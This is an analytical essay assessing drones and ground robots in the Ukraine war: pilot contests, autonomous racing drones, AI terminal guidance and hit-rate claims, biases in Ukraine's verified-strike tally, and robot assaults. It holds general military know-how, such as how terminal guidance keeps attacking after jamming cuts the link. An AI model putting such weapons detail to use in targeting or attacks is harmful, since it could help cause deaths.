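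A team that completes Deep Strike passes the tests of survival and mission completion but leaves the enemy's drone fleet untouched. Sending a team may not be the best way to hit the target, since a long-range one-way drone could cover the same 100 kilometres without risking eight people. A team, however, can watch the target, check that it is the right one and wait for a good moment, which matters most when the target moves. Nobody has published a trial that gave both methods the same target.

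### Special forces as drone pilots

Drone Crucible, held at Grafenwöhr in November 2026, tested how well elite troops fly drones. Seven teams of four or five people came from Britain, the United States, Germany, Latvia and Ukraine. They flew more than 400 sorties over three days, according to Forces News' *Royal Marines have the winning altitude as they beat rivals*. In the first task, each team had to find a target more than two kilometres away, confirm its identity with a reconnaissance drone, strike it and assess the damage. Next, pilots flew drones through two-storey buildings and narrow spaces. Finally, each team had to bring three drones onto one target in quick succession.

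Each task at the Drone Crucible contest in Germany had a different winner. A five-person team from 40 Commando, a Royal Marines unit, won overall, and the Ukrainians came second, according to h.ua's *Британська команда стала чемпіоном Drone Crucible у Німеччині* (2026). The organisers had announced a team from Ukraine's Special Operations Forces, but Militarnyi learned from its sources that those forces did not take part, and it could not establish which unit the Ukrainian team came from. The result is therefore not evidence that British commandos now fly better than Ukraine's special forces.

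The winning team came from 40 Commando, a Royal Marines unit of elite infantry that Britain does not count among its special forces. Its members came from different specialisms and had little time to prepare together, and their commanding officer was pleased that they did so well against experienced special operations pilots. This suggests that good troops can learn to fly attack drones quickly, though a contest with three tasks and seven teams is too small to show what kind of training matters most. The equipment may also have mattered. Teams could choose drones from ten manufacturers, and the maker of the Archer says the top three teams all flew its aircraft.

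Forces News calls this the first Drone Crucible, which is wrong unless it means the first for special operations forces. Task & Purpose's *No clear winner in military’s first ‘drone crucible’* reported that the host, the US National Drone Association, had already held a five-day event under that name in Florida in September 2025. Army Rangers and Navy SEALs took part alongside conventional American units. The organisers gave awards but named no overall winner, because the services' drone tactics were at such different stages of development. In one of the Florida scenarios, drones searched a building before soldiers went in and killed a simulated enemy. That is probably closer to how special forces will use drones than a contest between drones and special forces.

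The two events tested how well the crews could fly and work together when given a task and a safe place to fly from. Neither event had an enemy trying to jam the drones, hide from them or attack their pilots.

### Racing drones against champion pilots

In 2023, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues described Swift, an autonomous racing drone, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Swift raced three champion human pilots, one at a time, through an indoor course of seven gates and won 15 of 25 races. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. In the ten races it lost, it collided with its opponent four times, hit a gate four times and was slower twice.

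Swift carried its own camera, motion sensors and processor. One neural network located the corners of the gates in the camera image, and the drone combined this with readings from its motion sensors to estimate where it was. A second network turned that estimate into flight commands. It was trained by trial and error in a simulation, which the researchers corrected with measurements from real flights. Swift responded to what it sensed in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert human. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone travels one metre in 40 milliseconds and five and a half metres in 220.

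Autonomous drones and human pilots have both won more recent races. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi, using a single forward-facing camera and reaching nearly 96 kilometres an hour. In January 2026, at the next championship in the same series, the human pilot Minchan Kim narrowly beat an autonomous drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. On a prepared course, the best software is about as good as the best pilots. Champion pilots are rare, but an operator could copy the software to every drone in a fleet.

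The race course makes the task much easier, however. Its gates stand still, look alike and are designed to be visible. The software is given their order and has been trained many times on the same layout. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift could fail if its surroundings looked different from those it had trained in, for example because the light had changed. A battlefield has no marked route, and the target may be a person lying under a bush who is hard to distinguish from it. The drone also has to carry a warhead, which makes it less agile, and it may have to search for half an hour before it needs any racing skill.

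Fast reflexes are less valuable against people on foot than the race results might suggest. A soldier running at five metres a second covers about 1.1 metres during a human pilot's reaction time. That can turn a direct hit into a near miss, but a fragmentation warhead may still wound someone at that distance. Reflexes matter more against a fast vehicle or another drone. Races don't test whether a drone can find a team hiding in a wood, which matters more in that case than how fast it reacts.

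Even among human pilots, racing and fighting seem to reward somewhat different skills. Soldier's *Comp pushes skills out fast* describes a British military contest in which 32 units flew FPV drones through an inflatable obstacle course against the clock, then flew a more tactical exercise in which they had to interpret a reconnaissance feed and strike a target. A Royal Air Force pair won the race, and a pilot and spotter from the Welsh Guards, an infantry regiment, won the combat scenario.

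## What onboard guidance adds and how well it has been measured

In combat, onboard software usually flies only the last part of an attack, after a person has picked the target, which is a smaller job than it had on the race course. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one such attack as it appeared on the pilot's screen. The radio link fails several times during the approach. A menu then appears with a message that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. About six seconds later the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies to the marked point without further input.

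In a typical system of this kind, the software stores the appearance of the patch of video the operator marked and searches for it in every new frame. If the patch moves left of centre, the drone turns left. The camera and processor are on board, so the drone can continue the attack if it loses the radio link. According to its developers, cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russia's Tyuvik attack drone works in much the same way, homing in on a target after an operator has chosen it.

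Onboard guidance reduces the skill an attack requires, since the pilot no longer has to steer the final dive. It also removes the delays caused by the pilot's reaction time and the video link. It can extend a drone's useful range, because hills and distance tend to cut the link when a drone descends. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* retells a Reuters interview with a Ukrainian pilot who struck what looked like a tank about 20 kilometres away. He said there was "absolutely no way" he could have done it without guidance, but this is one pilot's recollection of a single successful strike.

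Somebody still has to find the target and judge whether a figure under a tree is a soldier, a farmer or a dummy. The drone also has to get close enough for its camera to pick out the target. If the link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack when the target drops his rifle and raises his hands.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

The clearest published comparison comes from research by Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS. Breaking Defense (2025) reported her finding that a drone with AI guidance is three or four times as likely to hit its target as a remotely controlled one. Outside analysts have to rely largely on Ukrainian units and developers for such numbers, and both have reasons to speak well of the technology. No army appears to have published a fair test, which would send drones with and without AI guidance against similar targets in the same sector, under the same jamming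 and with equally good crews.

The ratio depends on how much jamming there is, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 60 out of 100 drones reach the last stretch of their flight. If jamming then cuts off 70 per cent of them, 18 are left, and pilots who hit with two-thirds of those get 12 hits. If guidance takes over whenever the link fails and is as accurate as the pilots, 40 of the 60 hit, which is 3.3 times as many. But if jamming cuts off only 10 per cent, the pilots get 36 hits on their own and guidance adds only four.

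Fibre-optic drones would also avoid the jamming in this example, so a threefold advantage over radio-controlled drones doesn't imply the same advantage over fibre-optic ones.

Euromaidan Press also links to a Forbes article whose headline mentions a claimed hit rate of 80 per cent for Ukrainian AI drones but adds that human pilots "remain superior". Both claims can be true if the best pilots do even better when they have a clear picture. The hit rate also depends on where the count starts, and a manufacturer will prefer whichever starting point gives the higher figure. In the example above, the guided drones' hit rate was 67 per cent of the attacks that reached the last stretch but only 40 per cent of the drones launched.

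Fire Point makes the FP-1, a Ukrainian drone for targets more than 1,000 kilometres away. The company's Iryna Terekh told Trimble, in *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*, that the drone's success rate fell to 10 per cent after Russian air defences adapted to it. Drones of this kind mostly need no pilot for the final approach, so better steering alone would not have prevented most of the failures.

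### How many drones carry it

Bondar estimated that AI-guided drones made up about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's drone purchases before 2025, or about 10,000 aircraft, but warned that the true number might be much higher. She thought the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have guidance. If half of a fleet hits three or four times as often as before, the whole fleet's hits rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5, well below the "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" that Breaking Defense claimed.

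It is unclear whether Ukraine reached that share. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War thought the AI revolution on the battlefield had not yet arrived. Trench Art, a military newsletter, reports that guidance spread widely on short-range FPV drones from 2025 and on mid-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Other accounts describe the same general trend, but neither Ukraine nor Russia has published the proportion of its drones that carry guidance, so nobody can work out how many hits are due to the software.

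### What Ukraine's strike count contains

Ukraine's own tally is by far the largest body of data on drone attacks. Troops upload video of their strikes to DELTA, the army's battle management software. Specialists at Brave1, a government programme that connects soldiers with arms makers, then check the footage (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*). Each verified strike earns the unit electronic points to spend on drones, jammers and other equipment in Brave1's online shop. The defence ministry says the shop has delivered more than 774,000 items.

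Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* reports 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, all confirmed by drone video. The ministry has since given running totals for 2026 in *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) and *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026), and Averre reports the total for 19 November. Subtracting each total from the next gives these approximate figures.

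| Period | Verified hits | Russian soldiers reported hit | Soldiers per month | Hits per soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 820,000 | 240,000 | 20,000 | 3.4 |
| January to mid-June 2026 | 800,000 | 167,000 | 30,000 | 4.8 |
| Mid-June to mid-July 2026 | 200,000 | 26,500 | 26,500 | 7.5 |
| Mid-July to 19 November 2026 | 1,000,000 | 126,500 | 30,500 | 7.9 |

Total drone hits are a poor guide to how many soldiers drones are hitting. Monthly hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, but the number of soldiers hit stayed near 30,000 a month. This is partly because drones increasingly attack other drones. Ukraine counted about 59,000 Russian drones among its targets in August alone, according to the ministry's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes*, compared with just over 32,000 in all of 2025. Russian troops may also have exposed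 themselves less.

A hit also doesn't always mean a death. For 2026 the ministry counts soldiers "killed or seriously wounded". The ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* describes the figure of almost 240,000 as strike reports on enemy personnel, while UNN's *Last year, the Defense Forces eliminated 240,000 occupiers* (2026) reports a similar number of soldiers as "eliminated". For November 2025, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch that specialises in drones, reported hitting 8,473 soldiers and killing 4,868 of them, or 57 per cent, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine says drones hit 23,441 Russian targets in November*. If that share held across all units, the 240,000 would include roughly 138,000 dead.

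Estimating how many drones it takes to hit a soldier requires comparing the tally with the number of drones used. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army's research centre, puts Ukraine's consumption in 2025 at more than 200,000 a month. That is at least 2.4 million in the year, or about three drones per verified hit, ten per soldier hit and perhaps 17 per soldier killed. These averages are rough because a bomber drone can score many hits before the enemy brings it down, and some drones break or crash without attacking anything. Molloy's figure for 2024, only 10,000 a month, is hard to reconcile with that year's production of over two million, so her figure for 2025 also calls for some caution.

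### What the videos leave out

Video makes it hard for a unit to invent a strike, and few armies have documented their attacks so thoroughly. But no independent body audits the total. The ministry needs good results to win money from its allies, the units need points to buy drones, and Brave1 both checks the videos and runs the shop.

The larger problem is that crews earn nothing for misses. A crew that loses five drones and hits with the sixth has one video worth uploading, so the tally omits the five failures. Armies select again when they choose which clips to release to the public, and someone who watched a hundred of those clips might conclude that FPV drones almost never miss.

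Points may also influence what crews attack. A vehicle that another crew has already disabled is easy to hit, and the hit looks the same on film as one on a working vehicle. Checkers can catch some duplicates by comparing times and places, but crews may well have had good reason to hit the same tank with several drones before it stopped moving.

Ukraine's tally could underestimate the effectiveness of terminal guidance, even if it overstates that of drones in general. The software is most useful when the link has failed, which is also when the attacking drone can't send back a picture of the impact. Unless a second drone is watching, the strike may never be counted.

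### The drones' share of casualties

Molloy writes that drones cause about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 per cent of Russian equipment losses. Her research consists of interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers, so these percentages come from other people's assessments. She also urges Australia to invest in drones.

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), published by the French Institute of International Relations with support from NATO, similarly puts the share below 10 per cent in 2022 and above 70 to 80 per cent by 2025. Its footnote cites an interview with one captain, who commands a platoon of drone operators. He may well be right, but he sees one part of the front, and his job makes him likely to notice what drones do there.

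For Ukrainian losses, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction* quotes the radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov, who attributed 70 per cent of injuries to FPV attacks along roads near Pokrovsk. His data came from a single unnamed medical facility and included civilians. They excluded people who died before reaching the facility, and FPV drones were especially active on those roads.

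The ministry's percentages are higher still, but they measure drones' share of all strikes, not how often drones hit. In July 2026 it said that drones made about 90 per cent of strikes on enemy targets. In September, Mykhailo Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, put the share at 95 per cent (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Fedorov had championed drones in government and was calling for an "Army of Robots". A count based on video also favours drones over artillery shells, because drones carry cameras. And drones' share rises whenever artillery runs short of ammunition, even if drones hit no more often.

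Each of these sources has a stake in drones or a blind spot, but they agree that drones now cause most casualties. The exact share is much less certain than the frequent use of "80 per cent" suggests.

### Opening the battlefield data

Developers also use the same recordings to train software. In January 2026 Ukraine set up the Dataroom, with help from the American software company Palantir, so that Ukrainian companies could train their algorithms on military data (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). In March the government opened training on battlefield data to foreign partners. It offered them millions of constantly updated, labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Partners train their models inside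 the ministry's platform and get no direct access to the sensitive databases.

*Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Britain became the first foreign partner to join the platform, Avengers Labs, on 24 August. Ninety-two British companies applied and 12 got in. Denmark followed on 18 November. By then the archive held about five million labelled images, Averre reports. Ukraine hopes to get better weapons out of the exchange. It also wants to keep its allies' interest and funding in the fifth year of the war, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026).

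Developers disagree about how much the volume of data matters. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, 2026) that clean data and accurate labels mattered far more than the quality of the model. The founder of a German company credited his system's success partly to training on "millions" of videos. Another National Guard developer said each task needs its own training, since spotting a Shahed at long range differs from tracking a small quadcopter 200 metres away, and thermal images taken at night differ from daylight ones.

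Adding footage to the archive may not help software detect hidden special forces teams, because people can label only the soldiers they can see. If nobody notices a team in the images, it passes for ordinary woodland, and software trained on those images could learn to ignore similar teams.

Ukraine already uses the data to find targets as well as to steer towards them. The ministry says its Avengers software helps identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. It also says the software analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month, while DELTA carries more than 75,000 a day. If both figures count streams in the same way, Avengers analyses less than 5 per cent of DELTA's streams, and the 70 per cent claim is hard to believe unless operators send the software only the most promising ones.

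### Reported attacks without a human choice

The best-known claim that a weapon attacked people on its own comes from Libya. In 2020 forces of the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, supported by Turkey, drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo described the fighting in a United Nations (2021) report. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", along with other loitering munitions, had pursued supply convoys and retreating soldiers and attacked them from a distance. Its example of an autonomous weapon was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that explodes on its target.

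The "or" leaves open which weapon made any particular attack. In its next paragraph the panel writes that both kinds harassed the retreating troops, but it doesn't say whether the Kargu-2s were choosing their own targets. The phrase "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" describes how the autonomous weapons had been set up. The panel gives no date, place or victim for an autonomous strike. The "significant casualties" it mentions refer to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems.

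The panel formally found, in relation to the arms embargo, that Turkey had transferred Kargu-2s to Libya. It identified the weapons on 27 May 2020. The annex it cites for them is an infographic. A footnote to its wider account of the fighting lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published studies, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The text is good evidence that the weapon was in Libya, and some evidence that its users had set it to attack without a radio link. It does not establish that a Kargu-2 ever selected and killed a person by itself.

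More information might not have settled the matter. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says it is likely that the drones could recognise moving objects but lacked more advanced abilities, such as prioritising targets. It adds that witnesses on the ground could hardly have known whether an operator was in contact with the drones.

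Later reports from Ukraine have a similar weakness. Коваленко (2025), in *Українські дрони з ШІ змінюють хід війни*, retells a Financial Times article about drones striking Russian targets without a pilot, based on accounts from Ukraine's security service and developers. But "without a pilot" can also describe a drone that finishes an attack on a target somebody chose before the link failed. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that such systems typically don't find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026) reported that AI still could not fully replace the operator. Russia's V2U may be an exception, but the evidence comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a strong source on Russian weapons either.

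### How much of the killing is due to autonomy

A simple formula puts limits on the contribution of terminal guidance. If a share *g* of all drones has it, and those drones hit *r* times as often as the rest, then the fraction of hits that would not have happened without guidance is

g(r − 1) / (1 + g(r − 1)).

If *r* is 3.5, the middle of Bondar's range, guidance accounts for about 1 per cent of hits when 0.5 per cent of drones carry it, 20 per cent when a tenth do, and 56 per cent when half do. These figures are probably upper limits, because an army without guidance would have controlled more of its drones by fibre-optic cable.

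The timing suggests that drone numbers and pilots have mattered more than onboard guidance. Drones had already become the main cause of casualties by 2025, when guidance was only beginning to spread. Ukraine also used far more drones over the same period, and a fleet that uses ten drones for every soldier it hits still relies heavily on quantity. During 2026, as guidance reached more types of drone, the number of soldiers hit each month barely changed. It might have fallen without the software, because Russian jamming and tactics also changed, but the totals show no sudden jump in lethality.

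Terminal guidance probably accounts for a substantial minority of drone hits, and a larger share where jamming is heavy and crews have no fibre-optic drones. Weapons that choose their own targets account for very few hits, if any. Software also does not yet let a few operators control a large fleet. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukrainian units experimenting with coordinated attacks in 2024 usually sent three to eight drones against one objective, and that limited teamwork between people and machines was still more practical than autonomous swarms in early 2026.

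## Attacks and defences carried out without infantry

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade used about 30 drones and ground robots to attack a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. Infantry stayed back until the machines had finished. Each machine had its own operator, and no swarm software coordinated them. The fullest account is the Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), based on interviews with some of the unit's officers.

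The brigade's commander had asked his units whether they could organise such an attack within a week. They rehearsed it three times. Ground robots carrying machine guns or explosives then advanced while FPV drones and bombers attacked from above. The attack lasted an hour or two. Jamming stopped none of the machines, and the Russian FPV drones sent against them missed. One robot got stuck in the mud. Infantry then moved in and still held the position in February 2025.

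The brigade's spokesman announced the attack on television on 20 December, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) noted that he specified neither the date nor the positions destroyed. White (2025), in *Ukraine and Drone Warfare*, reports that an unnamed official told a conference in England the following month that the robots had also cleared mines. All of this seems to come from the Ukrainian side, including the intercepted radio messages in which the Russians allegedly panicked. The officers did, however, acknowledge the robot in the mud and admit that they had expected the attack to fail.

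Lyptsi is one of at least two attacks said to be the first of their kind. Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* (2026) credits Ukraine's Third Army Corps with the first fully unmanned assault, in July 2025, when FPV drones broke open Russian fortifications and ground robots followed with explosives.

### A squad killed near Dobropillya

Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, describes a smaller fight north of Dobropillya, in Donetsk region. Five Russian soldiers had slipped through the Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings. Ukrainian operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns, and no Ukrainian troops went near the buildings. Noone writes that the Russians were confident nobody knew they were there and never heard the robots, but since all five died, this is either the attackers' impression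 or a guess.

This group was only five men on foot behind enemy lines, so it resembled the team on its way to the radar station more than the defenders at Lyptsi did. But the Ukrainians had already found the men, which is usually the hardest part, and Noone doesn't explain how.

Noone writes that ground robots easily lose ordinary radio links, so the Ukrainians increasingly control them through Starlink, an American satellite internet service. Starlink has blocked Russian military use since February 2026. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, told Noone that Starlink is "not impervious" to jamming and that Russia is working with China on ways to block it.

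### Robots dropped behind Russian lines

In September 2026 the Third Army Corps announced that its heavy bomber drones had carried explosive ground robots over the front and dropped them in the Russian rear. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines* and many other outlets repeated the claim. Lrytas' *Pirmą kartą karybos istorijoje* (2026), a Lithuanian report, traces it to the corps' own post on Telegram. Ukraine's state-run UNITED24 Media gave two different distances, more than 10 kilometres in *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive* and up to 10 in *Operation Vivaldi Had a Secret Weapon*.

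*Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) reports that in July Russian sources circulated their own footage of a Ukrainian bomber drone carrying a ground robot. Axe links the footage to Operation Vivaldi, the corps' counteroffensive near the town of Lyman. Noone describes a July drop of a machine-gun robot, with an unclear outcome, on the Kinburn Spit, several hundred kilometres away on the Black Sea. Ukraine may have tried the idea in two places that month, or one of the two writers may have the wrong place. The footage shows that a drone could lift a robot, but not what the robot did after landing.

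The airdrops probably contributed little to Vivaldi's success. According to an officer quoted in Zoria's *Vivaldi’s secret weapon was the targeting, not the robots* (2026), reconnaissance located Russian command posts, which the corps then struck to disrupt communications. *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia’s drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026) reports an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War that Ukrainian armoured vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack. The institute took this as a sign that Ukraine had gained an advantage in drones there. Axe calls the operation "classic combined arms" with robots added, and mentions crewed aircraft as well as drones.

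Sources disagree on how much land the operation won. The corps claimed 176 square kilometres by 28 September, according to UNN. Axe puts the total at about 34 square miles, or 88 square kilometres. h.ua reports an outside estimate of about 200 square kilometres, made before the corps had confirmed the operation. Part of the gap may come from differences in what counts as land won. In its account of the first stage, the corps listed 75 square kilometres "cleared" of infiltrators separately from 10 square kilometres retaken from occupation. If the corps' total includes those 75, excluding them leaves about 100, much closer to Axe's figure.

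### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

The largest robot assault on record failed. Matusiak reports in *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) that the Third Army Corps sent 28 ground robots against a Russian motor rifle division near the Zherebets river. Eighteen each carried two anti-tank launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers to suppress the defenders, and eight were explosive robots meant to blow up in the trenches. Russian sources say they stopped the advance with massed FPV drones and munitions dropped from the air. Axe, who is generally enthusiastic about Ukrainian robots, accepts in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) that "the Russian drones won this time."

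Matusiak thinks jamming is the main obstacle to larger robot attacks, because hills and vegetation already weaken a ground robot's radio link. He recommends fibre-optic control or some artificial intelligence. That may be good advice in general, but the Russian account credits drones and bombs rather than jamming, and these could still hit a slow robot in the open even if its link were perfect.

Lyptsi is a more useful comparison. Both attacks used about 30 machines. At Lyptsi these included aircraft as well as ground robots, the defenders didn't expect robots on the ground, and the few Russian FPV drones that responded missed. Matusiak lists no aircraft in the later force, and by then the Russians had had almost two years to get used to ground robot attacks. They also had plenty of drones overhead. During Vivaldi, Ukraine dealt with the Russian drones before its armoured vehicles drove forward.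 In all three cases, control of the air just above the battlefield seems to have mattered more than whether the attackers on the ground were people or machines.

Matusiak counts the failed assault as a kind of success because no Ukrainian infantryman took part, so none died. That is a real benefit, but any failed robot attack would count as a success by that standard.

### Which attacks become public

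The 28-robot assault became known through Russian channels, where the Israeli military commentator Igal Levin noticed it. Russia had a reason to publicise the attack because its side had won. Ukraine also publicises Russian failures. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s “Raid” Brigade Destroys Russian Combat Robots Before They Reach the Front* describes a group of Russian supply robots that Ukrainian troops destroyed in November 2025. An attack goes unreported if both sides prefer to forget it, or if the robot overturns before anyone notices it.

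A success rate can't be calculated because failures are missing, as they are from Ukraine's strike videos. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. That total includes supply runs and evacuations as well as combat, so it doesn't show how many were assaults.

The reports are also vague about what happened on the Russian side. In a press release, taking an abandoned trench sounds much the same as taking a defended one. The Lyptsi account describes a strong position, but nobody has published how many Russians were in it.

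### Twelve people for ten kilometres

Robots matter to Ukraine largely because it is short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that in some sectors at most 12 fighters, the size of a single US Special Forces detachment, hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. That is one person every 400 to 800 metres. Front-line units often have 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some have only 30 per cent. Analysts put the army's shortfall at 300,000 people.

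Livingstone says the gaps are filled with drones, ground robots, sensor networks, minefields, and artillery that fires at targets the drones find. Euromaidan Press' *Six-hour tank assault, 29 armored vehicles, zero breakthroughs* (2025) describes a Russian attack near Volodymyrivka on 27 October 2025. The Russians came in scattered groups of four or five vehicles, by different routes and at different times, and hoped that fog would hide them from drones. Mines, prepared defences, artillery and drone crews together stopped them after more than six hours, and the Russians lost 15 vehicles.

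Russian forces had more success a few weeks later, in fog. Near Huliaipole, small groups advanced on foot or on motorcycles when Ukrainian drones couldn't fly, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 11, 2025* (2025). Its assessment of 15 November 2025 describes about ten Russian vehicles crossing the Vovcha river in fog. Ukrainian forces spotted them too late to stop the crossing, although they hit two tanks and five infantry fighting vehicles. *Ukraine Military Situation Report* (Kasapoglu, 2025) says heavy fog also helped Russian troops get through the lines at Pokrovsk. Infantry in a full trench have trouble seeing in fog too, but they can hear people coming, and attackers can't simply walk around them as they can when there is only one defender every 800 metres.

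Some robots now hold defensive positions in place of infantry. Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* describes one with a heavy machine gun and a thermal camera that held a position for 45 days, repelling assaults without a Ukrainian casualty. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) adds that it worked "two days at a time", which suggests that people had to service it in between. *Ukrainian Robot Guns Down Russian APC Packed With Troops* (Litnarovych, 2025) reports that Ukraine's 5th Separate Assault Brigade released footage in December 2025 of a similar robot stopping an armoured troop carrier at night. Both robots were remotely operated guns defending a known spot, which is easier for a machine than finding its way across a field to attack one.

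Ground robots are used more often for supply than for combat. An officer quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces repel assault near Kostiantynivka as Russian troops advance* (2025) said his side tried to move at least 80 per cent of front-line supplies by ground robot. But in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026), a commander in the Khartiia Brigade, the unit that attacked at Lyptsi, says FPV drones and mines have cut a robot's life near Kupiansk from 12–15 missions to three or four. If every sector were as dangerous, 25,000 missions a month would use up about 7,000 robots a month. Ukraine's whole stock is several thousand, according to Noone, so Kupiansk is probably much worse than average. Even so, holding a line with robots requires a constant supply of new ones.

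### The people behind the machines

Fewer than 100 people took part in the attack at Lyptsi, counting pilots, planners, and supply and support staff. That is about three people per machine, the low end of the three to six that CSIS gives for a typical drone strike. At the same rate, the "platoon" of 28 robots near Lyman would have needed up to 90 people, which is most of an infantry company.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the robots, because a human platoon also relies on cooks, medics and truck drivers. But the claim that machines save manpower needs more evidence than it usually gets. According to Matusiak, Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a unit of attack robots, says that robots replaced about 6,000 infantry during Vivaldi by doing up to 80 per cent of supply work and 90 per cent of evacuations. Zinkevych is not a neutral source, and his figure presumably counts the soldiers who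 would otherwise have carried the loads without subtracting those who drove, loaded and repaired the robots.

Colonel Erik Davis, a US Army special operations officer, argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) that using more drones currently requires more people. He points out that somebody has to load the munitions, adjust the settings and update the software. When a heavy ground robot breaks down, light troops can't carry it back, so a recovery team has to fetch it. Somebody also has to look after the satellite terminals or relay drones that keep the machines connected.

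Without infantry, most of the people involved can work from a cellar some distance behind the front, which is still dangerous but much safer than crossing a field under fire. A Russian unit called Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots. During Vivaldi the Ukrainians hunted it in turn, and their general said that his corps used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found, according to Zoria (2026), in *Russia’s Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots. In Vivaldi, it became the target*. Both armies evidently value a trained crew more than its drones.

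### Whether machines can hold ground

Noah Smith, an American economics blogger, makes the boldest case for drones. His *All non-drone militaries are obsolete* (Noahpinion, 2026) argues that any military not centred on drones is obsolete and that the age of the human infantryman is "rapidly drawing to a close". The argument rests mainly on cost. In an interview with Smith, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of a Ukrainian company that makes drone guidance software, compared a drone costing about $500 with a tank costing perhaps $5 million. At those prices an attacker can afford to lose thousands of drones for each tank.

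He concedes that nobody can yet hold territory without people, whose job, he says, is to hide in dugouts for months, alone or in tiny groups. This fits Livingstone's account of the front well. At Lyptsi, too, infantry had to arrive within hours to keep the ground the machines had taken. The 45-day robot is the best evidence that machines can hold territory alone, but it held one position in a line that people held elsewhere.

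Smith writes that Ukraine now uses around 60,000 FPV drones a day. That would be nearly 22 million a year, more than five times the 4 million that Azhnyuk says Ukraine made in 2025. Production has grown, but probably not by that much. Vivaldi, the most successful operation among these cases, used armoured vehicles and crewed aircraft as well as drones, so it supports the view that an army without good drones is in serious trouble, but not the view that an army should be built out of little else.

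Layton Mandle, a researcher at the US Army War College, took nearly the opposite view in May 2025. In *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (Mandle, 2025), he argues that drones are not a revolution because they haven't changed the outcome of wars, they still depend on people, and countermeasures are catching up. He thinks a true revolution would require swarms that operate without human control.

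Mandle's point about people has held up best. Every attack described here had human operators, and Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is as bad as he said. His expectation about countermeasures has proved less accurate. In the eighteen months after he wrote, drones became more important on both sides, and the most effective defence against the 28 robots was more drones. He also cited predictions that both sides would have to discuss peace terms in 2025, probably ending in a costly Russian victory. In late 2026 they were still fighting, and Ukraine had just retaken land near Lyman.

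Mandle's figures for vehicles are also hard to compare with Davis's. Mandle cites reports that FPV drones destroy only 10 to 15 per cent of vehicles, mostly after mines or missiles have immobilised them. Davis, writing seven months later in another War College publication, cites a report that FPV drones caused half of Russia's losses of T-90 tanks. Both could be right, because Davis's figure covers only one model of tank, and drones may be credited with destroying tanks that were already stranded.

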